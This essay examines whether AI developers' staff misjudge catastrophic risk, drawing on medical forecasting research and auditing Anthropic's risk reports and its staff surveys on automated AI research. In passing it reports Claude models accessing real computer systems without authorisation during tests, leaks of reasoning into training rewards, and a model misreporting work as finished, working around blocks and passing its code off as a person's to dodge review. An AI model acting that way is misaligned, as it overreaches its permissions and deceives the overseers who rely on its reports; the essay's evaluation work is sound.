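Doctors are far too hopeful when they refer patients to hospice, but some hospital and outpatient studies found no optimistic bias. Because doctors' errors vary with the circumstances, we can't infer from studies of doctors alone whether AI developers' staff underestimate risk. Comparing the conditions under which the two groups make their estimates is more useful.

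| Condition | Doctor forecasting survival | Staff estimating AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on past estimates | The patient's death, often within weeks | Outside tests for capability, occasional incidents for risk ratings, nothing for p(doom) |
| Reference class | Records of thousands of similar patients | Trend lines for capability, no agreed comparison for catastrophe |
| Personal stake | Small once treatment has stopped | Pay, shares, career and belief in the company's mission |
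| Attachment | To the patient | To the model and the colleagues who built it |
| Who bad news hurts | The patient, face to face | Strangers at a distance, the employer close by |
| Cost of error | Too short: distress. Too long: late hospice care | Too high: delay and expense for the company. Too low: harm, mostly to other people |

### Feedback and comparison cases

A doctor who refers a patient to a hospice could learn within weeks how far off the survival forecast was. In *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe review the research and conclude that experts tend to give poor probabilities when they lack background data or rarely find out what happened. American weather forecasters have plenty of data and feedback, and for some kinds of weather their judgement beat the statistical methods then available. Seeing many outcomes isn't enough if people have no reason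 to attend to them. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet in one study they were no better than other people at judging how often certain hands come up. A doctor who never compares forecasts with dates of death is in much the same position.

Staff at AI companies have much less to learn from. Outsiders can test whether a model has reached a capability threshold, but staff get feedback on a risk rating only when something goes wrong. Safeguards make even that feedback harder to interpret. Wright and colleagues retell the example of a waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly, serves them badly and then gets bad tips, which seem to confirm the guess. With AI, safeguards can instead make a correct high rating look wrong. If a company rates a risk as high, adds safeguards and sees no harm, nobody can tell whether the rating was too high or the safeguards worked.

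There is also no agreed reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases to start from. Starting from earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, leads to a tiny p(doom), while starting from what happened to other species when humans spread across the world leads to a large one.

Neither shortage pushes estimates in a particular direction, but both make errors larger and let any bias a person already has persist. They are also a reason not to defer to insiders merely because they are insiders. Wright and colleagues examined nine studies comparing how experts and the general public judged the risks of various hazards, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate.

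### Money, mission and attachment

A doctor gains little from a hopeful forecast for a patient who has already stopped treatment, but employees of AI companies often hold shares in their employer. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Employees whose savings depend on the share price have a reason to hope that the dangerous thresholds are far off, that present models are safe and that the industry isn't heading for disaster. This incentive should therefore make all three kinds of estimate too hopeful.

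The company's mission can bias staff estimates in both directions. Jacob Coxon, the researcher in Nolan's headline, wrote that people at Anthropic know how dangerous the technology is but are racing to build it before anyone else, on the theory that no rival would be as careful. That theory assumes that powerful AI is very dangerous, since otherwise the world would not need an especially careful developer, and that the company's own models are safe enough for it to carry on. An employee who wants to feel that the job is justified therefore has a motive to overrate the danger from AI in general and underrate the danger from the company's own systems. This bias would produce a high p(doom) alongside a low risk rating for the company's models. The same combination would appear if both estimates were right, so it is not enough to show bias.

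Attachment probably deserves little weight, since the Chicago survey found no detectable link between how long a doctor had known a patient and hopeful forecasts. If it does matter, its effect depends on the question. Staff who are proud of a model would overrate what it can do, which makes a threshold look closer, and excuse its misbehaviour, which makes the risk look smaller.

### Bad news and the cost of being wrong

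A doctor gives the prognosis to the patient in person and may soften it out of pity. An AI employee who gives a high p(doom) is speaking to millions of strangers, so has less reason to soften it. But managers, colleagues and investors are closer at hand and more likely to mind a bad rating of the company's product. Speaking out can also have consequences for the employee. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust, an account they dispute. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

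A company that rates a risk too high immediately bears the expense of delay and extra safeguards, while most of the harm from rating it too low falls on others, perhaps years later. This should lead companies to rate risks lower.

For capability thresholds, whether a developer's estimates lean towards optimism or alarm depends on how much a "yes" would burden it. Anthropic is unsure whether Claude Mythos 5.1, a model it released in September 2026, has reached the threshold for known weapons. It deliberately leans towards alarm and applies the safeguards anyway, as it did with Mythos Preview, because it can bear the burden.

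Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon used to cover AI that can "significantly help" the people who might make them. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reported that Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its models may give such people significant help, but judged that they do not meet the new definition. They might well have met the old one. Anthropic did add restrictions on some biology research, so the change did not remove protection. But anyone who asks staff whether a model has crossed a threshold should first find out what happens if it has.

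The next table shows which way each condition should push each estimate. "Hopeful" means a threshold looks further away or a risk looks smaller than it is.

| Condition | Threshold judgement | Risk rating | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor feedback, no reference class | Larger error, no lean | Larger error, no lean | Largest error, no lean |
| Pay and shares | Hopeful | Hopeful | Hopeful |
| Belief in the mission | Unclear | Hopeful | Alarming |
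| Attachment to the model | Alarming | Hopeful | Little effect |
| Discomfort of bad news | Hopeful | Hopeful | Hopeful in official statements, little effect elsewhere |
| Cost of error | Alarming if safeguards are cheap, hopeful if they are expensive | Hopeful | Little effect |

The medical pattern is most likely to recur in the risk rating, because it is the only estimate that all the motives would push in the same direction. For thresholds and p(doom), the motives conflict, and only evidence about actual estimates can show which has the stronger effect.

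### Anthropic's upward revisions

Anthropic's published ratings of misalignment risk have risen over time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated it very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated it very low but higher than for earlier models, and in August the company moved to "low". One would expect some increase even from perfect raters, because each document covered more capable models than the last. The August increase is more interesting because Anthropic attributed it to incidents that its testing had not predicted.

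On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August.

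Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, and thought the models had attacked real targets because they took them for part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that interpretation. The model Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but the evidence available to it pointed the other way, and making that evidence clearer did little to change its behaviour until the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed based on what the model wrote. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a fourth incident, and its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment of this severity.

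All of these errors were on the hopeful side. The company had attributed the limits of its first analysis to its haste to disclose. Haste alone would explain why the search missed something, but it explains less well why the first interpretation was the more favorable one.

The gap in the biological filters gives a cleaner comparison, because Anthropic assessed the risk from the same models over the same period twice. The filters, which block help with biological weapons, did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test models. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could have spotted the problem without checking the raw conversations. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February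 report. In August it changed its February assessment from "very low" to "low".

The harm seems to have been slight. An automated review flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and nearly all of them came from Anthropic's own teams or from people it had asked to probe the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the rating was still too low given the gap the company had left open, and Anthropic sensibly concluded that other gaps it doesn't know about are more likely than it had thought.

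Something similar happened with the models' written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning to check what a model is doing, and they try to keep it from affecting the rewards in training, because a model might then learn to write reasoning that looks good. Mowshowitz quotes the August report, in which Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all such leaks were removed and then found more. For one model, the leak had affected 5.1% of training episodes.

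Counting these cases doesn't show that the company is biased, because even an unbiased rater would make visible corrections mostly upwards. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its safeguards have a serious hole, and the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% without the hole and 1.1% with it. Its estimate should then be 0.3%. If it finds the hole, the estimate rises to 1.1%, which might change the rating from "very low" to "low". If a thorough search finds nothing, the estimate falls to 0.1% and the rating stays at "very low". Incidents therefore expose ratings that were too low, while ratings that were too high almost never come to light.

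A long series of numerical ratings would distinguish bias from bad luck, but no company has published one. The repeated discoveries do suggest that Anthropic underestimated how many holes it had, at least until August. But its staff do not seem to have all leaned the same way. Anthropic had one of its models review the draft against internal records, and the review described the decision to increase the rating to "low" as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing both ways.

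### Forecasting one's own projects

Better data exist on how technology workers forecast their own company's affairs. Google ran internal prediction markets, where employees traded contracts that paid out if a stated event happened. The price of a contract served as the event's probability. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that these prices were too optimistic. Newly hired employees tended to trade on the optimistic side, and the bias was significantly stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. The share-price result is the most relevant here, because a day's movement is unlikely to carry much news about any particular internal project, but it changes how wealthy and cheerful employees feel.

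*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) compared Google's prediction markets with markets at Ford and a third firm. At all three, prices beat the forecasts of the company's own experts, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%. Optimism was the most notable flaw at Google, but it was not common to all three firms. It also tended to shrink as more experienced traders bet against it and less skilled ones left. Those traders won or lost money when the outcome arrived, but staff who rate catastrophic risk never reach that point, so no such market corrects any optimism they start with.

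People are also too hopeful about their own work. In *Exploring the "planning fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students to predict when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. People in the same set of studies did not underestimate how long others would take. Students finishing theses differ greatly from engineers securing an AI system, but a rating that relies on a safeguard being ready on schedule is open to the same mistake.

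In capability forecasts, optimism about one's own projects leads to the opposite error, overstating the danger. Engineers who overestimate how much their model will do, and how soon, expect it to reach a threshold earlier than it will, because success in building the model also brings the danger nearer.

### The September 2026 warnings

If AI staff behaved like the Chicago doctors, they would tell the public something more reassuring than they believed. In September 2026, several instead gave public warnings. Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, writing "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.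 He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, and his colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as Lichtenberg reported. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies (press counts range from 1,100 to 1,400) had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

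Hubinger's figure is at least as high as the wider field's estimates. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about humans losing control of advanced AI. Marks's remark about seniority also counts against money being the main influence, since senior staff usually have the most shares. But it is only his impression, and no company has published its employees' estimates by rank.

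The warnings are consistent with Anthropic's ratings. Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models remained low and that he was worried about superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He had also been one of two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot report that rated the risk from the company's models as very low. Belief in the mission would predict this combination of low ratings for current models and warnings about future ones, but so would the view that the danger lies mostly ahead.

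Coxon also said, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If so, the estimates they communicate are more hopeful than the ones they formulate, as the doctors' were. But this is one former employee's report of private conversations, and the signed July letter shows that at least some senior people were willing to make their worries public.

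### Whether the warnings were marketing

Critics argued that warnings about a product that might destroy the world raise the company's value by implying that the product is very powerful. They also argued that the warnings invite regulations that the largest companies can most easily afford. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that people widely took Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing" shortly before the share listing. If the critics are right, an insider's high p(doom) overstates the risk for commercial reasons.

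Coxon replied that he had nothing to gain. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* recounts that he left Anthropic after about four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. That rules out one motive for Coxon, but not for Hubinger or Marks, who stayed. Goedecke offers a better reply for them in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, pointing out that people in the field have been thinking and writing about this danger since the mid-2000s, when there were no AI companies' shares to promote. Axios added that the dozens of insiders its reporters had been talking to for months sounded increasingly frightened, but said the warnings were impossible to validate.

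The reaction would also have been a strange goal for a marketing campaign. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, called for Anthropic's listing to stop until someone had investigated the claims. Some individuals may still have had an opportunistic motive, but the long history makes it more likely that most of those who gave the warnings believe them.

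Several critics disputed the estimate itself. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the message a "doom loop". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, saw cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines and that enlarging today's language models won't be enough. He also doubts that AI systems will work out the missing steps themselves. This is his main disagreement with Hubinger, whose 10% estimate depends on superintelligence arriving within the decade. AI companies can point to work that models already do, such as Claude writing most of the code that Anthropic merges into its products. But by Anthropic's own account, this had not doubled the pace of its research by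 August.

The size of the reaction shouldn't affect anyone's estimate. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February with a similar warning, his post reached about a million. Lichtenberg explains the difference partly through an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. This makes later staff surveys harder to interpret, because if many employees now answer "10%", some may have reached that figure themselves and others may be repeating Hubinger's.

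### Who takes the jobs

The people who gave these warnings are a self-selected group. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to enter the field, so its experts on average expect human-level AI too early. In the predictions it examined, researchers working on general-purpose AI expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did, though AI Impacts concedes that the first group might know more. The argument is about dates rather than risk, but dates affect risk estimates, because someone who expects superintelligence in five years will put more of the danger into the next decade than someone who expects it in fifty.

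The same reasoning applies to safety jobs. Suppose half of all AI researchers put p(doom) at 2% and half at 20%, for an average of 11%. If the worried half are three times as likely to take safety jobs, the average among safety staff will be 15.5%, even though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly. Hubinger, Marks and Benton work on safety, so their estimates are probably higher than the average at Anthropic. Coxon, who worked on training models, is a partial exception.

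Resignations have the opposite effect. If the most frightened employees leave, as Coxon, Sharma and Hinton did, a survey of the remaining staff will give a lower figure than one taken before they left. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. A company's average p(doom) therefore depends a good deal on who it hires and who stays, and a survey organiser needs to know both before drawing strong conclusions from it.

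Comparing industry with academia should help to separate the employer's influence from the profession's, but surveys have measured other things. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) includes a survey of about a thousand American AI experts. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Working for a company may make people more hopeful about companies, but it may equally be that people who trust companies go to work for them.

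A larger international survey found no such gap for existential risk. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3% named a threat to human existence, a share that was much the same in industry and academia. Another 4% named the alignment and control of AI, and about 11% named malicious use.

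Karanam takes this as a corrective to talk of extinction. It does show that most researchers think first of other concerns, but it doesn't show what probability they give to extinction. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe in thirty years and a near certainty of AI-written propaganda this year might reasonably name the propaganda. Respondents also came from the whole field, and staff at the few companies building the most powerful models are a small part of it.

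### Feeling faster while working slower

The best evidence that technical staff can misjudge AI's effect on their own work comes from a randomised trial. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR recruited 16 programmers to work on large software projects to which they had each contributed for years. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers predicted beforehand that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI. The outside economists and machine-learning experts whom METR asked did no better, predicting savings of nearly 40%.

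In terms of speed, the developers thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal pace and were working at about 0.84 times. They overstated the effect by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size matters when a company's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. If AI had really raised staff's speed by a factor of 1.4, the same error would have them report more than 2. (The speed of individuals is also not the same thing as the pace of a company's research, which depends on computing power and much else.)

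METR's finding applies to the tools of early 2025, and newer ones almost certainly help developers more. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a follow-up with later tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some did not submit the tasks on which they most wanted it. The trial therefore lost the cases where AI was likely to help most. By September 2026, METR expected Mythos 5.1 to speed up researchers noticeably. It still suspected that Anthropic's staff had overestimated their speed-up from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, in an April survey where the average estimate was about fourfold.

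When staff overestimate how much AI helps them, a capability threshold looks closer than it is. This is an error towards alarm, but the enthusiasm for AI behind it may also make staff too hopeful about risk. Nolan reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic hope more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. A researcher who thinks AI has quadrupled the pace of safety work will find that plan more reassuring than it deserves. So staff's estimates of their own speed-up are not enough to label them optimists or pessimists.

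A company can also overcorrect. The 2025 result is now well known, and it gives managers a credible reason to discount any report that AI is speeding up research. If they keep discounting these reports by the same amount as the tools improve, they will recognise a real acceleration too late.

### Belief, best guess and statement

Asking doctors separately for their probabilities, their best guess and what they would tell the patient was useful because the answers differed, and those distinctions matter for AI staff too. Axios notes that inside a lab a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. One employee might think the risk is about 10% in every future they find plausible. Another might be evenly split between a view that the risk is 1% and a view that it is 19%. Both would answer "10%", but good news from alignment research could lower the second employee's estimate to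 nearly 1% and hardly change the first's.

The risk people then state in public can be higher or lower than their best guess. Coxon accuses executives of sounding calmer than they are. Anthropic did the opposite with its August rating, publishing "low" although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. Similarly, in about one in eight of the Chicago doctors' answers, the doctor would have told the family to prepare for less time than the doctor privately expected.

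The size of the doctors' error can't be used to correct estimates from AI developers' staff. Multiplying Hubinger's 10% by the Chicago study's 5.3 would give a chance of extinction above 50%, and dividing by it would give about 2%. The medical data don't justify either adjustment or show which would be right, since a worried safety researcher and a company defending its product may be wrong in opposite directions. An organiser who wants to know how far statements at a particular company differ from beliefs has to ask the same employees for both, as Lamont and Christakis did with the doctors.

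## Checking a published estimate: Anthropic's staff surveys on automated AI research

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to judge whether the model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was then its threshold for automated AI research. Its automated tests could no longer settle this. On one suite of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled the threshold out, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It reported in the model's system card that none of them believed the model could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months.

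In its February Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low". METR reviewed the argument and concluded that this rating also rested mainly on the survey. Anthropic has published the staff's first answers and METR has described the questions, so readers can trace the estimate from the answers to the rating.

### From sixteen answers to "very low"

Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether there was a better than 50% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that gives a model instructions, memory and access to other programs). Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Nearly a third initially gave an answer that suggested danger.

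Anthropic then contacted those five because some of their other answers didn't fit, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of them either had an easier or different threshold in mind or took a "more pessimistic" view of the model's abilities on reflection. Anthropic then reported the result as none out of 16.

Anthropic's wording became firmer from one document to the next. The system card gave the first answers in full and called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". Anthropic also wrote the extra safety report that crossing the threshold would have required. The summary of an earlier version of the card said that none of the 16 thought the model could fully automate the job, and then that some thought it already could with powerful enough scaffolding. The Risk Report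 left out the first answers and the follow-up, and its summary described the model as "far from" able to automate research.

Some of that firmness was justified, because Anthropic had meanwhile raised the threshold to replacing whole research teams or dramatically accelerating their work. A model that can't replace an entry-level researcher can't replace a whole team, so the survey is relevant to replacement, but it has little bearing on acceleration. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the direction of the research. Progress could then speed up enormously even though no researcher's job had been fully automated.

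### What the numbers can support

Even if all 16 people had plainly said no, a fair number of their colleagues could have disagreed. If 17% of such staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). So at the usual 95% confidence level, zero out of 16 is compatible with any share up to about 17%.

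METR found that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. If that person counts as a yes, the result is one out of 16 and the upper bound rises to about 26%. If we take the five people's first answers at face value, the share could be anywhere from 11% to 59%. These bounds are valid only for a random sample, but Anthropic chose the 16 people deliberately. It included people from infrastructure and maintenance roles because its earlier surveys had focused on heavy users of the models.

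The share of staff who think an event is likely differs from the probability they give it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covers both a 45% chance and a one-in-a-million chance. If everyone thought the chance was 45%, Anthropic could still truthfully report that nobody thought replacement more likely than not.

The answers limit what the group's average probability could be. If the five first answers meant 50% or more and the other eleven meant less than 50%, the average was between about 16% (if the five meant exactly 50% and the eleven meant zero) and about 66% (if the five meant 100% and the eleven meant almost 50%). If everyone ended up below 50% after the follow-up, the average could be anything from zero to almost 50%.

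Replacing a junior researcher is not itself a catastrophe, so a rating of catastrophic risk also depends on how likely that ability is to lead to one. Suppose again that "very low" means less than one in a thousand, and that a catastrophe of this kind requires a model with that ability. If there is a 40% chance that the model has it, the rating is right only if the ability leads to catastrophe less than once in 400 times. If the chance is 1%, the rating is right even if the ability leads to catastrophe almost one time in ten. The survey was too coarse to separate these cases, so the Risk Report needed either a finer question or an argument about how likely the ability is to lead to catastrophe.

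### The faults METR found

METR published its review in May 2026, under terms that let Anthropic veto it. Anthropic had shared the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR rated each fault as minor or significant, and none as critical, its rating for faults severe enough to make it doubt the main conclusion. The table covers the faults in the survey and in how Anthropic reported it. The last column gives an assessment of which way each fault pushes the result, which METR does not provide for every fault.

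| Fault | METR's rating | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| No answer lower than "<50% chance" | Significant | Hides how low the estimates were |
| Staff may misjudge AI's effect on their work | Significant | Either way |
| One missing answer counted as a "no" | Significant | Too hopeful |
| Only the five contacted again | Minor | Too hopeful |
| Title and wording announced the purpose | Minor | Too hopeful |
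| Risk Report dropped the word "modest" | Minor | Too hopeful |
| Only 16 respondents | Minor | More random error |

Anthropic called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and opened it by telling staff that it was a main input for ruling ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, "out or in". The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". An employee could easily tell which answer the company expected and which would create work for colleagues. METR thought the title, the opening and the table's label could all nudge staff towards a reassuring answer, though it did not object to them knowing the survey's purpose.

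In a post introducing its review, METR objected that Anthropic had reported the missing answer as a negative. Anthropic explained that this person was "clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it means the person did not answer the question asked. METR suggested reporting that one participant had not directly answered and that fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. Anthropic was expected to correct this and to restore the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements in scaffolding, so METR dropped both complaints from an updated version of its review.

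METR rated the follow-up as only a minor issue, although it changed the result more than anything else did, from five out of 16 to none. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with people who said yes tends to lower the count even when nobody feels pressure. Suppose that three of the 16 really think the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and that everyone has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, 2.4 of the three and 2.6 of the other 13 would say yes, for a total of five, the number Anthropic got. Contacting only those five would remove the 2.6 mistaken yes answers but miss the 0.6 mistaken no answers, so the final count would average 2.4 instead of three.

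This effect is too small to explain a fall to zero. In the example, the chance that all three would have misread the question, leaving nobody to find, is under 1%. So either hardly any of the five had held the view, or some changed their minds when a colleague asked. Anthropic reports both misreadings and changes of mind, but not how many of each. The counts matter because correcting a misreading makes the survey more accurate, while a change of mind in conversation might reflect either better thinking or deference.

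METR doubted that staff were well calibrated, and their errors could run in either direction. METR's earlier trial had found that programmers overstated how much AI sped them up, and the same bias would make staff too quick to think a model could replace a researcher. But staff also had to forecast what three more months of tool-building would achieve, and those who had spent little time with the model could easily underestimate that. On one code-optimisation task, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one, so staff who had used only the standard scaffold would not have seen the better result.

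The staff's answers about their own productivity are hard to interpret for the same reason. They ranged from a gain of 30% to one of 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all 16 answered, removing the highest answer would cut the mean to about 115%. The median, a doubling, is close to the result of a separate survey in which METR (2026) asked technical staff how much AI raised the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had its earlier findings in mind. They may have been more accurate, or they may have overcorrected. Either way, what people know seems to affect their answers, which supports METR's concern about Anthropic's title and wording.

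Another weakness, which Anthropic itself disclosed, was that it had not decided in advance what result would rule the threshold out. It wrote only that it would "broadly expect" a model at the threshold to get many yes answers across most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 might or might not count as many, and anyone who decides that after seeing the answers can hardly avoid being influenced by them. The survey was advisory in any case, since the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, described the last step as the chief executive deciding "whatever he wants".

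### Why METR still agreed with the rating

METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original Risk Report. METR had tested the model itself, and by May the public had been using it for months with no credible report of it automating much of a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately given METR examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it. METR found these helpful but still thought it needed outside evidence.

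In February, Anthropic did not yet have the evidence from months of public use. Its rating was probably right, but it had not yet shown that. An audit should assess separately whether an estimate was correct and whether the developer had shown it to be correct at the time. A weakly supported estimate that turns out to be correct is no reason to trust the same method with the next model, which may be closer to the threshold.

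METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it was "uncertain" whether the first fact was enough to establish the second. One reason was that AI might accelerate research without fully automating it. Another was that Anthropic had assumed AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was likely but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

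### The Mythos Preview survey

Anthropic repeated the exercise in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, and surveyed 18 people. According to the system card, one thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and another four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic did not follow up with the respondents this time, but said the numbers would probably go down if it did, as they had for Opus 4.6.

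Publishing the first answers without adjustment was an improvement, but the remark about follow-up has weak support. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had followed up only with people who said yes, so the count could only fall or stay the same. Following up with all 18 people might have lowered or raised it.

If the four meant exactly 50%, the one person was certain and the other thirteen were below 50%, the group's average probability was between 17% and 53%. That range is hardly more informative than the Opus 4.6 result, and even its lower end is far from "very low".

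The two surveys also produced nearly the same share of alarming first answers, 31% for Opus 4.6 and 28% for Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview's gains in ability were above the previous trend, so a survey that tracked ability well should have shown a rise. The lack of one may be due to chance. Even if 40% of staff would have given an alarming answer, a sample of 18 would include five or fewer such answers about one time in five. Anthropic may also have surveyed different kinds of staff, or staff may have raised their idea of what a researcher's job requires as the models improved. The card does not give enough information to tell.

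Anthropic concluded that the survey was "consistent with" the model falling short of the threshold. That conclusion is true but weak, because the same answers would also fit a model that could replace junior staff in some teams.

### After the surveys

The survey was no longer the main evidence in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic wrote that its staff had been using the model heavily and that it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement from conversations with employees and from watching how research was going. The officer could consider far more evidence than 18 short answers, but outsiders have no survey question or answers to examine, and Anthropic conceded that it was hard to make the basis for the judgement clear to others.

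Anthropic relied on the same reasoning in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The card's contents list no staff survey, though one could be among the internal measures of research speed that Anthropic did not publish. Anthropic instead examined 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version, with Claude helping to find the failures. The model had stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 of them, reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't in 16, and worked around a block instead of stopping in nine.

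These counts are more specific than survey answers, and outsiders can do arithmetic with them. The most common failure affected 4.6% of uses. But Anthropic gave no figure for human researchers doing the same work, so a reader cannot tell whether 4.6% is a lot. Some of the failures would clearly be strange in a competent employee. In one case, the model tried to present its own code as a person's work to avoid a second review.

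The June card also shows why an auditor should compare the summary with the detailed section. The summary at first described the risk from misalignment as "low", while the detailed section described it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary sixteen days later. The error overstated the risk and appears to have been a simple mistake.

In July, Anthropic again judged that a new model, Claude Opus 5, was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. In August it raised its rating for automated research from "very low" to "low", according to its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer distinguished between models and it saw early signs that research might be accelerating. Its measures also lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration. According to a news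 item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic said AI had already made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of such a report, but Mowshowitz noted the trust had not done so.

Both the August report and the September card drew on CoBench, an Anthropic test that provides a better kind of evidence than the staff surveys. CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic stated that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Anthropic therefore regards a score below 85% as ruling out replacement, whereas the staff surveys had no such stated threshold.

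Anthropic still relied on staff impressions after introducing the new test. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, but Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful, and Anthropic suggested that the test might be underrating the model. Anthropic may be right, but a company that trusts a test only when it agrees with the staff is still letting the staff's impressions decide.

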